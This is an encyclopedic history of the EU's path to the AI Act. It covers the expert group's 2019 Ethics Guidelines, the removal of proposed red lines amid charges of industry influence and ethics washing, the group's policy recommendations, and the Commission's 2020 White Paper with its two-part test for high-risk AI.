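# Before the EU AI Act: the High-Level Expert Group, the White Paper and the 2021 proposal

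## The expert group and its Ethics Guidelines, 2018–2019

The AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in 2024. The European Commission had begun work on the subject in 2018, starting with voluntary ethics guidelines for companies. By April 2021 it had drafted binding rules. Several ideas in that draft go back to the guidelines.

The Commission is the EU's executive, and normally only it can propose EU laws. The European Parliament, which EU citizens elect, and the Council, made up of ministers from the national governments, decide whether to pass them. DG CNECT, the Commission's digital policy department, ran the expert group that wrote the guidelines, and it later led the drafting of the law.

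The Commission's expert groups have no part in lawmaking, and the Commission is free to use or ignore their advice. It had about 700 active groups in 2019, according to *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019). Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer at KU Leuven, had coordinated the AI group at DG CNECT. In the article, she describes the group's work in detail and in places defends it.

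Guidelines from an expert group have no legal force. Neither does a white paper, in which the Commission itself sets out options for future policy and asks the public to comment. A legislative proposal is the full text of a law as the Commission would like to see it. It binds nobody until Parliament and the Council adopt it, usually after substantial changes.

### The 2018 strategy and the call for experts

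The Commission published a strategy, "Artificial Intelligence for Europe", on 25 April 2018 at the invitation of the European Council (the heads of state or government of the member countries). Its three pillars were more investment in AI, preparation for the social and economic changes AI would bring, and an adequate ethical and legal framework. In December the Commission and the member states added a plan of around 70 actions that aimed to raise public and private investment to at least €20 billion a year over the next decade.

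Ethics thus entered EU policy alongside industrial policy, and the European Commission openly linked the two. In *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a policy statement known as a Communication, the Commission argued that people would hesitate to use AI they did not trust, and that an ethical approach aimed at "building a competitive advantage for European AI companies".

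The Commission had called for experts on 9 March 2018, some weeks before it published the strategy. In June it appointed 52 people to the High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG), chaired by the Finnish businessman Pekka Ala-Pietilä. They came from 28 countries, and 44% were women. The members included academics, company representatives and campaigners, and critics soon attacked the balance between these groups.

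The expert group's mandate was to write two reports. The first, the Ethics Guidelines, was for people who build and use AI systems. The second, a set of policy and investment recommendations, was for governments and EU institutions, and any advice on new binding law belonged there. Smuha cites this division in her reply to critics who complained that the guidelines bound nobody. The Commission had asked for a non-binding text, so in her view the critics were wrong to direct that complaint at the experts. That seems fair to the experts, but it leaves open whether the Commission should have asked for guidelines first.

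Governments, professional bodies and research institutes had been publishing many lists of AI principles, and a company trading across the EU could reasonably wonder which one to follow. The Commission therefore wanted a single European text, with enough practical detail to show an engineer how to apply a principle such as "transparency".

### How the group worked

The group had six months from its first meeting to produce a draft, and three more to revise it. It met nine times between 28 June 2018 and 19 March 2019, and members discussed a great deal online between meetings. Smuha concedes that nine months was very short for a group of 52 with two reports to write. Another Commission group, on digital change in labour markets, had the same amount of time but only nine members. Some of the loudest criticism of the timetable came from the AI experts themselves.

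Under its rules of procedure, the group adopted texts by consensus and voted only if consensus was impossible. Any member could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion instead. Smuha argues that the consensus rule stopped any one interest from imposing its views on the others. She adds that on some of the most disputed points, the disagreements did not follow those interests at all. One such point was whether the list of concerns should include artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical machine able to learn any intellectual task a human can. Members were still arguing about it in the last hour of the last meeting.

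In the end, all the group's members signed the guidelines and none wrote a dissent, but they were agreeing to the document as a whole. According to a note on the first page of the final text, they did not necessarily agree with every statement in it.

The draft became public on 18 December 2018. Officials from the member states gave their views at a meeting on 22 January 2019. The consultation closed on 1 February with over 500 comments, according to the European Commission's official page for the draft, *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018). Many of the comments contradicted each other. Some readers found the tone too pessimistic about AI and others found it too optimistic, and the experts themselves were divided in roughly the same way.

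### From fundamental rights to a checklist

The final Ethics Guidelines came out on 8 April 2019. They run to 41 pages in three chapters, as Ó Fathaigh (2019) noted in *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The chapters move from the abstract to the concrete, starting with the idea of "trustworthy AI", which has three components. Trustworthy AI is lawful, meaning that it complies with existing laws that apply to it. It is ethical, meaning that it respects ethical principles and values even where no law requires it to. It is also robust, both technically and in its social setting, because a system built with good intentions can still do harm when it fails.

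The first chapter takes four principles from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and from international human rights law: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability. Explicability covers both whether people can understand how a system works and whether someone is accountable for what it does.

The AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) uses human dignity to show how a principle can be derived from a right. The right to dignity implies that every person has worth simply as a human being. From this the experts derived the principle of autonomy, that people should be free to make choices about their own lives. Autonomy in turn needs practical support, such as informed consent, because a person who does not know what a system will do with her data has not really made a choice.

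The decision to base the guidelines on rights was also partly tactical. Experts who disagree about ethics can often agree on a charter their countries have already signed, and Smuha describes the decision as an important step towards common ground. The digital rights organisation Access Now, which had a member in the group, credited the guidelines for the same choice in *Algorithmic accountability*, because there is no consensus on ethical standards as such. It also pointed out that guidelines are only ever voluntary.

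The second chapter turns the principles into seven requirements. The table lists each requirement with its topics, as Smuha gives them, and matches the requirements by name and content to the ten headings of the December draft.

| Requirement in the final text | Topics under it | Nearest headings in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | fundamental rights, human agency, human oversight | Governance of AI autonomy; Respect for human autonomy |
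| Technical robustness and safety | resilience to attack, fallback plan and general safety, accuracy, reliability, reproducibility | Robustness; Safety |
| Privacy and data governance | privacy, quality and integrity of data, access to data | Respect for privacy; Data governance |
| Transparency | traceability, explainability, communication | Transparency |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | avoidance of unfair bias, accessibility, participation of those affected | Non-discrimination; Design for all |
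| Societal and environmental well-being | sustainability, social impact, society and democracy | none |
| Accountability | auditability, reducing and reporting harm, trade-offs, redress | Accountability |

All seven requirements apply to every AI system, though not with equal weight. The European Commission thought that a program that recommends an unsuitable book could be supervised less strictly than one that misdiagnoses a cancer.

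The third chapter turns the requirements into an assessment list, a set of questions for the team that builds or runs a system. The preliminary list in the draft includes questions about who is accountable if things go wrong, whether there is a stop button, and whether users can find out that a decision came from an algorithm.

### An illustration: screening job applicants

An invented case shows better than the list what all this would ask of a developer. Suppose a company builds software that ranks job applicants by their CVs, and trains it on one employer's hiring decisions over the past ten years. (The group did not work through such a case. The four uses it picked for detailed treatment in the draft were medical diagnosis and treatment, autonomous driving, insurance premiums, and profiling and law enforcement.)

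If the employer mostly hired men in those years, the software may well learn from the data to prefer men. Under the requirements on data governance and fairness, the developer has to look for such patterns before training, decide which definition of fairness suits the product, and measure the product against it. The draft also warns that a test is worthless if the same people appear in both the training data and the test data. Fairness includes accessibility as well, so an application form that a blind person cannot use is a failure even if the ranking behind it is even-handed.

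Human oversight can take three forms. With a "human in the loop", a person takes part in each decision. With a "human on the loop", a person monitors the system and can step in. With a "human in command", a person decides whether and when to use it. For the hiring tool, the strictest form would require a recruiter to look at every application before the company rejects anyone. The AI HLEG wrote in the draft that someone who uses AI at work must be allowed to depart from its recommendation, but a recruiter with one afternoon to review four hundred applications may not be able to use that freedom in practice.

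Transparency requires the developer to keep records of how the tool produced each ranking, to tell applicants that software is involved, and to explain the outcome in terms they can follow, as far as possible. Accountability adds outside audits, because hiring affects fundamental rights, and some form of redress for people the tool has treated unjustly. The experts wrote in the draft that an explanation and an apology might matter at least as much as money after a case of discrimination.

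Two of the requirements then conflict. The developer needs to know applicants' ethnicity to find out whether the tool puts an ethnic minority at a disadvantage, but the privacy requirement weighs against collecting it. The group mentioned this kind of conflict in the draft and said developers should reason it through and document their decisions. But the list contains no figure for how large a gap between groups is acceptable, and no authority is responsible for reading the documentation. The list gives a conscientious developer useful issues to consider, but a careless one could rush through the questions in an hour. The experts warned against this sort of box-ticking but had no means of preventing it.

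### What changed between the draft and the final text

The law-firm blog Inside Privacy's *EU High Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) compared the final version with the draft and found it tidier, with more on existing law and on requirements that conflict. The treatment of law changed because of the consultation. In the draft, trustworthy AI had only two components, and the first combined fundamental rights, existing regulation and ethical principles under the label "ethical purpose". Many commenters objected that this blurred the difference between what a company must do and what it ought to do. At worst, it might suggest that ethics could replace law.

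The group set up a small legal task force to review the text. The task force's work led to the separation of "lawful" from "ethical" and to a clearer account of fundamental rights, which are both moral claims and rights that people can enforce in court. The group also restated that it did not intend the guidelines to replace or discourage regulation. The draft had already said this, but evidently it had not reassured people.

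The final guidelines cut the draft's five principles to four by dropping beneficence, or "do good", under which AI systems should improve individual and collective well-being. The draft had taken the five from AI4People, a project that had added explicability to four principles familiar from medical ethics. The project's lead author, the philosopher Luciano Floridi, also sat in the expert group. Smuha names beneficence among the most controversial points in the group but does not report the arguments on either side. Much of the principle's content, including sustainability, the UN's development goals and the health of democracy, moved to the new requirement on societal and environmental well-being. The demand is weaker there, at least in the Commission's summary, where it is mostly to take effects into account and encourage sustainability.

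The text became stricter on trade-offs. In the draft, the experts had written that "there is no set way to deal with such trade-offs", and had suggested going back to the underlying rights and bringing in an ethics expert. Commenters wanted more guidance, so the final version has a section on trade-offs. It tells developers to weigh conflicting requirements openly, but it also states that certain rights and related principles, such as human dignity, are absolute and may not be balanced against other goods. If no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the system "should not proceed in that form".

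This is the closest the Ethics Guidelines come to a prohibition, and it is an odd one because it doesn't specify any use of AI and leaves the developer to judge when the condition holds. Some members had wanted a list of prohibited uses, but the Guidelines don't include one.

### The Commission's response and the revised list

The Commission published its Communication on the same day as the guidelines. It welcomed the group's work, supported the seven requirements and encouraged companies and public bodies to apply them, while noting that the guidelines created no new legal obligations. A Communication needs the agreement of the whole college of commissioners and all the departments, and Smuha says that expert group reports rarely become the subject of one. She attributes the quick agreement to the group's mixed membership, which had already resolved many of the disagreements the departments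 would otherwise have had.

The assessment list was the least finished part of the guidelines. The group had planned to test it on a few real uses before publication, and had promised versions tailored to the four uses named in the draft, but ran out of time. In *Ethics guidelines for “trustworthy AI”*, Gasparotti and Hoffmann of the Centre for European Policy, a German think tank, called the guidelines a useful first step and found the list helpful, but wanted concrete examples.

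The experts proposed testing the list in public, and the Commission agreed. The pilot ran from 26 June to 1 December 2019. Participants could answer an open survey or upload comments to the European AI Alliance, the Commission's online forum on AI, and the group interviewed selected organisations in depth (European Commission, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, 2019, the official page for the final text). The Commission extended the group's mandate by a year to allow for this work.

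The revised version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), appeared in July 2020 as a document and a prototype web tool. It is a self-assessment, so the organisation answering the questions also judges the answers. The Commission had said it would wait for the results of the pilot and then "propose any next steps", but it published a White Paper on binding rules five months before ALTAI came out.

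## The removal of red lines and the charge of ethics washing

The Ethics Guidelines contain no list of prohibited uses, although the expert group had planned to write one. The job went to Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online fashion retailer Zalando. They were to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out whatever the benefits.

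The two held several workshops and drew up a list. Klöver and Fanta name four of the listed uses in *No red lines*, an article that the research and advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch published in English. These are research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens as in China, automated identification of people by facial recognition, and covert AI, meaning systems that hide that they are machines.

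### From red lines to critical concerns

By the time the group published its draft on 18 December 2018, it had placed all four uses under the heading "critical concerns". The group admitted in the draft that its members had not agreed on how far, if at all, these uses were a concern, and asked the public for advice.

Most of the entries mix a warning with a qualification. The experts supported the European Parliament's call for a binding position on autonomous weapons, but added that such weapons could reduce collateral damage. They wrote that large-scale scoring of citizens' "moral personality" by public authorities endangers freedom, "especially" when it is disproportionate or has no clear purpose. For scoring in a limited area of life, they asked for transparency and ideally a way to opt out. They wanted the default assumption to be that people have not consented to being identified, though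 they thought identification desirable in some cases, such as detecting fraud. They came closest to a firm rule on covert AI, writing that a human always has to know whether she is dealing with a person or a machine.

In the final version the concerns moved from the first chapter to a last section, where they follow examples of the opportunities AI offers.

The meetings were closed, so the only accounts of them come from people who attended. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that the many industry representatives had pushed to erase the term "red lines" from the whole document. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, another member, identified one of these representatives as Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of DigitalEurope, a trade association whose members include Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to the two journalists. Three years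 later, EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) reported that the chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, had told Metzinger to remove every reference to "non-negotiable" uses. According to Metzinger, industry members had threatened to leave if the word stayed in.

Both named witnesses were on the losing side, and the story of the ultimatum comes from Metzinger alone. There is also indirect written evidence. Microsoft had no seat of its own in the group, but one of its lobbyists, Cornelia Kutterer, commented publicly on the December draft. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Tech Companies Shaping the Rules Governing AI* quotes her as praising the group for presenting the uses as "concerns" and not as "red lines". Her comment shows that Microsoft liked the outcome, but not who brought it about. In the same article, Bonefeld-Dahl says that the group's work was balanced and that Europe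 needed to avoid misuse of AI without stopping innovation.

*The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) is less careful and presents it as fact that industry representatives removed the red lines because they wanted a "positive vision". It also describes the group as dominated by industry. Metzinger's account is plausible and Pachl's supports it, but nobody has published minutes that would settle the matter.

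### Who sat in the group

The critics blamed the group's membership, though their counts differ. Klöver and Fanta counted 23 people from companies among the 52 members, or 26 with the lobbying associations, which is half the group. They also counted ten consumer and civil rights bodies but only four ethicists. EUobserver also counted 26 business representatives, but out of 56 members, with 21 academics, three public agencies and six civil society organisations.

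Slides that Metzinger showed at the European Parliament on 19 March 2019 help to explain the gap between ten and six. They divide the group into 23 people from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. These add up to 52, so trade associations and public bodies, which EUobserver listed separately, must be in those categories, most likely under civil society. EUobserver's total of 56 is harder to explain, because the Commission appointed 52 people. EUobserver reports that the European Trade Union Confederation got in only after one of its member unions withdrew to make room. Its total may therefore exceed 52 because it counts everyone who ever served.

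Either way, business held half the seats or slightly less. Pachl thought this was too much for the group's task, and some companies had more than one link to the group. The software company SAP had an employee in the group, belonged to DigitalEurope, and had Ala-Pietilä on its supervisory board. Pachl also found it remarkable that the group had no academic expert on data protection. Thiébault Weber, the trade union confederation's representative, complained that nobody knew the selection criteria. The Commission had published criteria in its call for experts, as Smuha notes, but this did not show how it applied them. According to internal documents cited by EUobserver, the Commission had first planned for more civil society experts and fewer from companies. A spokesperson defended the final choice by pointing to the members' varied expertise and views, and said there were few ethicists because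 the group's work was not only about ethics.

EUobserver also found that at least nine of the academics and civil society members belonged to institutions, including the technical universities of Munich, Vienna and Delft, that had funding ties to large technology companies. Google and Microsoft funded Luciano Floridi's Digital Ethics Lab at Oxford, and he declared direct funding from Google and Facebook for a paper on AI principles that he published while in the group. In 2019 he also joined Google's advisory council on AI, which the company cancelled a week after announcing it. Andrea Renda held a Google-funded chair at the College of Europe and was a senior research fellow at the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank whose paying members include Google, Facebook and Microsoft.

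Both men denied any conflict of interest. Floridi said he did all his research and advisory work "without influence from funders". Renda said that Google had taken no part in selecting him for the chair and had never interfered in his work, and that he had acted as an independent member of the group.

Palladino's *The role of the epistemic communities in the 'constitutionalization' of the Internet* reports that only 19 of the 52 members sat in a personal capacity, which required them to be independent and free of conflicts of interest. Most of the others represented organisations, so a company's delegate broke no rule by defending the company's view. EUobserver asked to see the experts' declarations of independence, but the Commission refused because they contained personal data.

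These ties are a poor predictor of how a member behaved. Bergmann worked for Zalando but helped to draft the red lines. Access Now, which takes some money from technology companies, says it pushed for red lines and criticised industry's dominance. Google's representative proposed copying part of the company's ethics guidelines into the European text, but members refused. One of those who described the incident to EUobserver was Sabine Köszegi of the Technical University of Vienna, which is on the list of institutions with funding ties.

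Mohamed Abdalla, a researcher at the University of Toronto, told EUobserver that academics critical of large technology companies are less likely to apply for posts those companies fund, so friendlier views end up overrepresented in universities and in policymaking. His argument does not depend on anyone changing their mind for money.

### Metzinger's argument

Metzinger made his case in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019, as the guidelines came out. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* reproduces his opening argument that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy, so the idea of trustworthy AI is "conceptual nonsense". He added that good, robust AI will make an unethical company or government more effective at behaving unethically.

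Metzinger thought the phrase "trustworthy AI" made no sense and was used for commercial reasons. In his view, it helps to develop future markets, and the ethics debate serves as decoration for a large investment strategy. He called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", and their vagueness makes them unlikely to hinder investment.

*The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Haggstrom, 2019) quotes Metzinger's claim that industry "organizes and cultivates ethical debates to buy time", distract the public, and prevent or delay effective regulation. Metzinger called this "ethics washing", a term Wagner had already used in 2018 in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*.

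Metzinger's point about trust is the weakest part of his argument. Others had raised it during the consultation, and Smuha points out that the final guidelines resolve it by applying the word "trustworthy" to everyone who develops, deploys or uses a system as well as to the system itself. A dishonest company would therefore not count as trustworthy, however good its software was. But the guidelines are voluntary and give no one the job of checking, so Metzinger's practical worry remains.

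The claim about buying time is more serious and harder to prove, because it concerns motives. Metzinger defined ethics washing on his slides as organising ethical debates "in order to" delay, avoid or replace regulation. There was certainly some delay. Klöver and Fanta report that in November 2018 the expert group stopped discussing new laws because it feared the guidelines would be late. They add that this suited DigitalEurope, which saw little need for stricter laws. But a tight timetable would explain the interruption as well as an industry plan would. Smuha notes that many existing EU laws already applied to AI, that the Commission never announced a moratorium on new ones, and that its incoming president, Ursula von der Leyen, had promised to propose legislation in her first 100 days.

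Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but also "the best in the world on the subject", and said that the United States and China had nothing comparable. He thought the guidelines' basis in European fundamental rights was excellent, but that the substance on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies had been destroyed.

He wanted universities and civil society to take over the debate from industry, and thought that only the next Commission could realistically draw the red lines. He also proposed on his slides that 12.5% of the planned investment go to a European ethics centre and a network across universities. This would have benefited his own profession, though he proposed it openly.

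### The quarrel over long-term risks

The experts also argued over a fifth entry in the draft's list of concerns, which dealt with AI far more advanced than any that existed. It gave three examples. The first was artificial consciousness, which might create suffering in machines. The second was artificial moral agents, systems that reach moral judgments on their own and act on them, which might make it harder to hold humans responsible. The third was artificial general intelligence (AGI) that improves itself without supervision and might lose its alignment with human values, even if its designers had built those values in carefully.

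The experts wrote in the draft that such developments might be very unlikely from today's perspective, but that some could do very great harm. Because of this expected harm, they wanted to keep the risks in view and invest in understanding them better. The draft described this subsection as "highly controversial" within the group.

Metzinger was among those who had argued for including long-term risks from AI. Klöver and Fanta report that Floridi and the ethicist Virginia Dignum threatened to withdraw if these concerns stayed in the document. Towards the end of the work, Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, helped Metzinger prepare some text, but none of it appeared in the final version. Only a footnote remained, recording that some members saw strong AI, artificial consciousness and superintelligence as possible long-term risks, while "many others consider this unrealistic".

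Smuha says that most members accepted the need to assess long-term risks but disagreed about whether these particular developments counted as such. In his article, Metzinger listed the neglect of long-term risks among the faults of a text he blamed on industry, but the two people reported to have threatened to leave over the issue were academics. Floridi had funding from Google, as EUobserver later showed, but people with no such funding also found the scenarios too speculative. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that a company asked for the cut.

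### The coordinator's defence and a study of the members

In a reply to the critics published in August 2019, Smuha cited the consensus rule, the absence of dissents and the non-binding mandate. She also observed that the sharpest disagreements were often not between interest groups.

The consensus rule is a weaker defence than it looks. It prevents any group from forcing its text on the others, but it also gives a determined minority a good chance of blocking text the others want. Dignum and Floridi used that power over long-term risks, and so did industry members if they threatened to leave over "non-negotiable". A vote might not have saved the red lines either, because 26 votes against would have denied them a majority. The absence of dissents is also weak evidence of agreement, since even Metzinger signed.

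Her point about the divisions is stronger, but her examples are AGI and the principle of beneficence. She does not say that the members' views on red lines also cut across the interest groups. Red lines were within the group's mandate. A non-binding text can still name uses that nobody should pursue, and the slides Metzinger showed in March list "Red Lines" among the intended contents of the guidelines.

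Nicola Palladino of the University of Salerno studied the group from outside to find out whether it was an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy goal. He used CVs and biographies to map the past and present affiliations of all 52 members. He found that 29 were linked through shared organisations, such as IBM or the engineers' association IEEE. Another seven, all from private firms, formed a separate network. The remaining 16 shared no affiliation with any other member, and civil society organisations were most concentrated among them.

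He then coded public statements on AI by 40 members, having found nothing suitable for the other 12. Of the 40, 28 had said that AI brings both potential and risks, 25 had called for "human-centric" AI, and 22 had referred to human or fundamental rights. Palladino concluded that the members shared a set of beliefs. He found them divided only on regulation, with members from business warning against heavy-handed rules and civil society members wanting specific legislation. Even there, he thought the two sides were closer than in earlier debates about technology.

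These results make it less likely that industry and its critics were far apart on principles. But the shared beliefs are broad, and a company can call for human-centric AI sincerely or because it sounds good. Its public statements would look the same either way, so they cannot refute a charge of ethics washing. For some members, Palladino also had to use their organisations' position papers, which may not reflect what the members themselves thought. He had no transcripts of the meetings, so he could not trace how members' views shaped the final text or who had the red lines removed. His finding about regulation does fit the critics' account, however, because a red line is a demand for a firm limit.

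### The June 2019 recommendations

The group's second report, AI HLEG's *Policy and investment recommendations for trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019), came out on 26 June. Some of its 33 recommendations were tougher than anything in the guidelines, which had appeared without red lines less than three months earlier. ALLAI, an organisation that several group members had founded, summarised the report in *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*. The summary includes the items "Ban AI enabled mass scale scoring of individuals" and "Define red lines", the latter in dialogue with stakeholders.

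The table compares how the December draft and the June recommendations treat the four uses, using summaries from ALLAI and Inside Privacy's *Two new developments from the EU High-Level Working Group on AI* (2019).

| Use on the original list | December 2018 draft | June 2019 recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | support for a binding position, with a note on possible benefits | monitor and restrict development |
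| Citizen scoring | a danger to freedom; transparency and ideally an opt-out for limited scoring | ban mass-scale scoring |
| Identification by facial recognition | assume no consent; use proportionately | refrain from unjustified tracking and identification through biometric recognition |
| Covert AI | people must know, or be able to check, that they are dealing with a machine | require systems to disclose that they are not human |

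Press reports sometimes made the recommendations sound stricter than they were. According to Access Now's *EU should ban AI-powered citizen scoring and mass surveillance, say experts*, a reposted news story, the group wanted to ban both practices. ALLAI's summary uses the word "ban" only for scoring, while on surveillance it says governments should "refrain from disproportionate and mass surveillance". VentureBeat's *EU AI experts urge nations to avoid mass surveillance* (2019) quotes a warning that a pervasive surveillance system would be extremely dangerous "if pushed to extreme levels". A government could therefore argue that its own system is not extreme.

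The requests for binding law were cautious too. Smuha writes that the group called for the "exploration" of binding rules on the critical concerns. For systems that could significantly affect people's lives, it asked policymakers to consider mandatory traceability, auditability and oversight before use. Inside Privacy also uses the word "consider" when describing a compulsory assessment of such systems. In the same report, the experts warned against "unnecessarily prescriptive regulation". WiredGov's *AI HLEG publishes recommendations for Trustworthy AI* quotes this line, finds it hard to reconcile with the call for new rules, and argues that the Commission should wait for the results of the pilot before deciding on any oversight.

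Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl, opponents over red lines, jointly led the report's work on regulation. Pachl later told EUobserver that the result was "rather watered-down". Access Now's *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions* welcomed the ban on scoring and the call for criteria for red lines, but complained that the report's main aim was to get as much AI into use as possible. The legal scholar Michael Veale (2020), in *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations*, faulted the group for hardly acknowledging the power and infrastructure behind the modern information economy.

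Even so, the recommended ban counts against the simplest version of Metzinger's account, in which industry members would have blocked any prohibition. The same group, with about the same share of industry members, asked for one within three months. Companies may have found it easier to accept a ban in advice that the Commission could ignore than in guidelines that they would be expected to follow.

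## The February 2020 White Paper and the public consultation

In June 2019 the expert group had asked the Commission only to explore binding rules. A month later Ursula von der Leyen (2019), the Commission's future president, promised to "put forward legislation" on the human and ethical implications of AI in her first 100 days in office. Her programme as candidate, *A Union that strives for more*, set the same deadline for a European Green Deal, a minimum wage instrument and binding measures on pay transparency.

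In *#EUinTwo*, a commentary from a public affairs consultancy, Maenpaa (2020) writes that the timetable surprised companies, Commission departments and even some incoming commissioners. According to Maenpaa, policymakers then scaled the promise back from "legislation" to a "legislative initiative" and finally to a white paper. Two days before the white paper was published, Agence Europe described the promise as one to present a strategy, in *Commission is finalising its proposals on artificial intelligence and data*. In its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the European Commission left out the word "legislation" when it recalled that its president had announced "a coordinated European approach".

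The White Paper came out on 19 February 2020, 80 days into the 100 in which Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had promised to propose AI legislation. It set out policy options instead of a draft law. The deadline was never realistic, because the Commission normally consults the public and studies the costs before it proposes a law of this size. Still, the promise made it awkward for the Commission to stop at voluntary guidelines.

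### The leaked draft and facial recognition

An 18-page draft of the White Paper had leaked on 17 January (cep, *European Strategy on artificial intelligence*, 2020). One idea in it was to ban both public and private users from using facial recognition in public places for perhaps three to five years, while experts worked out how to assess its effects. Stolton noted in the EURACTIV article *EU Commission Mulls Facial Recognition Ban In AI ‘White Paper’* that a ban could disrupt Germany's plans to install the technology at 134 railway stations and 14 airports.

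The headlines emphasised the ban more than the draft did. Fortune (2020) quotes the Commission calling the ban "a far-reaching measure that might hamper the development and uptake" of facial recognition. Statewatch's *EU mulls five-year ban on facial recognition tech in public areas* points out that the Commission preferred to enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Stolton also lists five regulatory options from the draft. The Commission thought it would most likely combine three of them: binding requirements for high-risk AI, changes to safety and liability law, and a system of public oversight. Special rules for facial recognition belonged to one of the other two options.

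By February a new draft had dropped the moratorium and left the decision to each member state. The Financial Times reported the change in an article that The Irish Times republished as *EU backs away from call for blanket ban on facial recognition tech*. One of its unnamed sources said the Commission's departments had never seriously discussed a ban. Another said the "security community" opposed it because they considered facial recognition a good tool. Both could be right, but it remains unclear from their accounts who put the idea into the earlier draft.

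In the final text, the Commission promised a "broad European debate" on the circumstances, "if any", that might justify remote biometric identification in public places. It defined this as establishing the identities of several people continuously and at a distance by checking their faces or other bodily features against a database. The Commission distinguished this from authentication, in which, for example, an automated border gate compares one traveller's face with one stored image.

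The Commission could point out that EU law already prohibited using biometric data to identify people, except under specific conditions. Even so, this was the second proposed prohibition of facial recognition to disappear before publication; the first had been among the expert group's red lines. On the day the White Paper was published, Kayser-Bril complained in AlgorithmWatch's response, *EU Commission publishes white paper on AI regulation 20 days before schedule*, that the Commission did not seem to consider prohibiting AI systems an option at all.

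### Investment and trust

The White Paper has two main parts: an "ecosystem of excellence", about investment, and an "ecosystem of trust", about rules. Europe invested about €3.2 billion in AI in 2016, compared with around €12.1 billion in North America and €6.5 billion in Asia, and was far below its own target of €20 billion a year. In the first part, the Commission proposed centres for research and testing, a €100 million pilot fund for AI and blockchain companies, and a programme to help public bodies buy AI systems.

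The Commission linked the two parts with its argument from 2019 that people need to trust AI before they will use it. Kayser-Bril objected that the Commission valued regulation only as a way to encourage adoption. That is fair for much of the text, though the Commission also discussed discrimination, surveillance and the difficulty of challenging a decision made by a machine.

The White Paper also gave more specific reasons for considering a law. Product safety law did not clearly cover software sold on its own, generally did not apply to services, and concentrated on risks present when a product first went on sale, although a system that learns or receives updates can become dangerous later. Some of the evidence for binding rules came from testing the expert group's voluntary guidelines. Over 350 organisations had tested the assessment list in the guidelines, and their feedback showed that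 existing law in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability and human oversight.

The Commission also feared that member states would each set their own rules for AI. Malta had a voluntary certification system for AI, Denmark had just launched a prototype "Data Ethics Seal", and Germany's Data Ethics Commission had called for five levels of regulation, from no rules to a complete ban. The European Commission concluded that new legislation specifically on AI "may be needed".

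### The test for high-risk AI

The Commission did not want to burden every AI product, so it proposed to reserve the new requirements for high-risk AI. An application would count as high-risk if it met both of two conditions. First, it had to belong to a sector where significant risks were likely. The law would contain a complete list of these sectors, and the Commission suggested healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector. Second, the use itself had to be risky, judged for example by whether it could affect someone's legal rights or cause injury, death or significant damage.

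Software that decides on applications for social security benefits would probably be high-risk. The Commission mentioned social security among the parts of the public sector it might list, and listing it would meet the first condition. A refusal affects the applicant's legal rights, so the software would also meet the second condition.

A hospital's appointment system fails the test because, although healthcare is a listed sector, the Commission thought that a scheduling flaw would not normally be serious enough to justify legislation. *Artificial Intelligence White Paper* (2020), a commentary by the law firm NautaDutilh, found this a poor example, since the timing of surgery is often crucial to a patient's safety. The objection is a good one, because a program that books routine check-ups and one that decides who has an operation first are both scheduling systems, and the company selling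 them would need to know in advance how an authority would classify each.

The test was narrow because an AI system had to meet both conditions. In the leaked draft, according to Stolton, either a risky sector or a risky use would have been enough. Under the final version, an AI system outside the listed sectors could do serious harm and still fall outside the new rules. The Commission itself seems to have overlooked this in places. To illustrate human oversight of high-risk AI, it used a system that rejects credit card applications, although finance is not among the sectors it suggested.

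The White Paper allowed exceptions. The use of AI in recruitment, or in ways that affect workers' rights, would be high-risk in any sector. So would remote biometric identification and "other intrusive surveillance technologies". The CV-ranking software described earlier would therefore have faced binding requirements even at a clothing retailer. NautaDutilh expected the Commission to adopt a broader criterion that did not depend on the sector, and the 2021 proposal did abandon the two-part test.

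### Requirements, checks and a label

For high-risk AI, the Commission proposed requirements on training data, record-keeping, information for users, robustness and accuracy, and human oversight, plus special requirements for remote biometric identification. Most of these can be traced to the seven requirements in the Ethics Guidelines. One of the seven, societal and environmental well-being, has no counterpart on the list. The White Paper mentions it instead in the part on investment, as a principle that the EU's plan for AI investment "could" address.

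The developer of the benefits software would have to train it on data that adequately represented applicants of different sexes and ethnic backgrounds. It would have to record how it had chosen the data and built the system, and sometimes keep the data, so that an authority could trace a bad decision. The benefits office would need to know what the software was for, how accurate it was and under what conditions it worked. The Commission used this case as an example of strict oversight, in which only a human may reject an application, and suggested that a stop button might be enough for a driverless car.

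These requirements would have had much more force than the expert group's assessment list, which left developers to judge their own answers. High-risk AI would have to go through a "prior conformity assessment", a check before it went on the market, as many products in the EU already do. Independent bodies designated by the member states might do the assessing, and could examine the algorithm and the training data. A system that failed might have to be retrained in the EU, and one that kept learning might need repeated checks. National authorities would continue to monitor systems in use. All of this would also apply to foreign companies selling in the EU.

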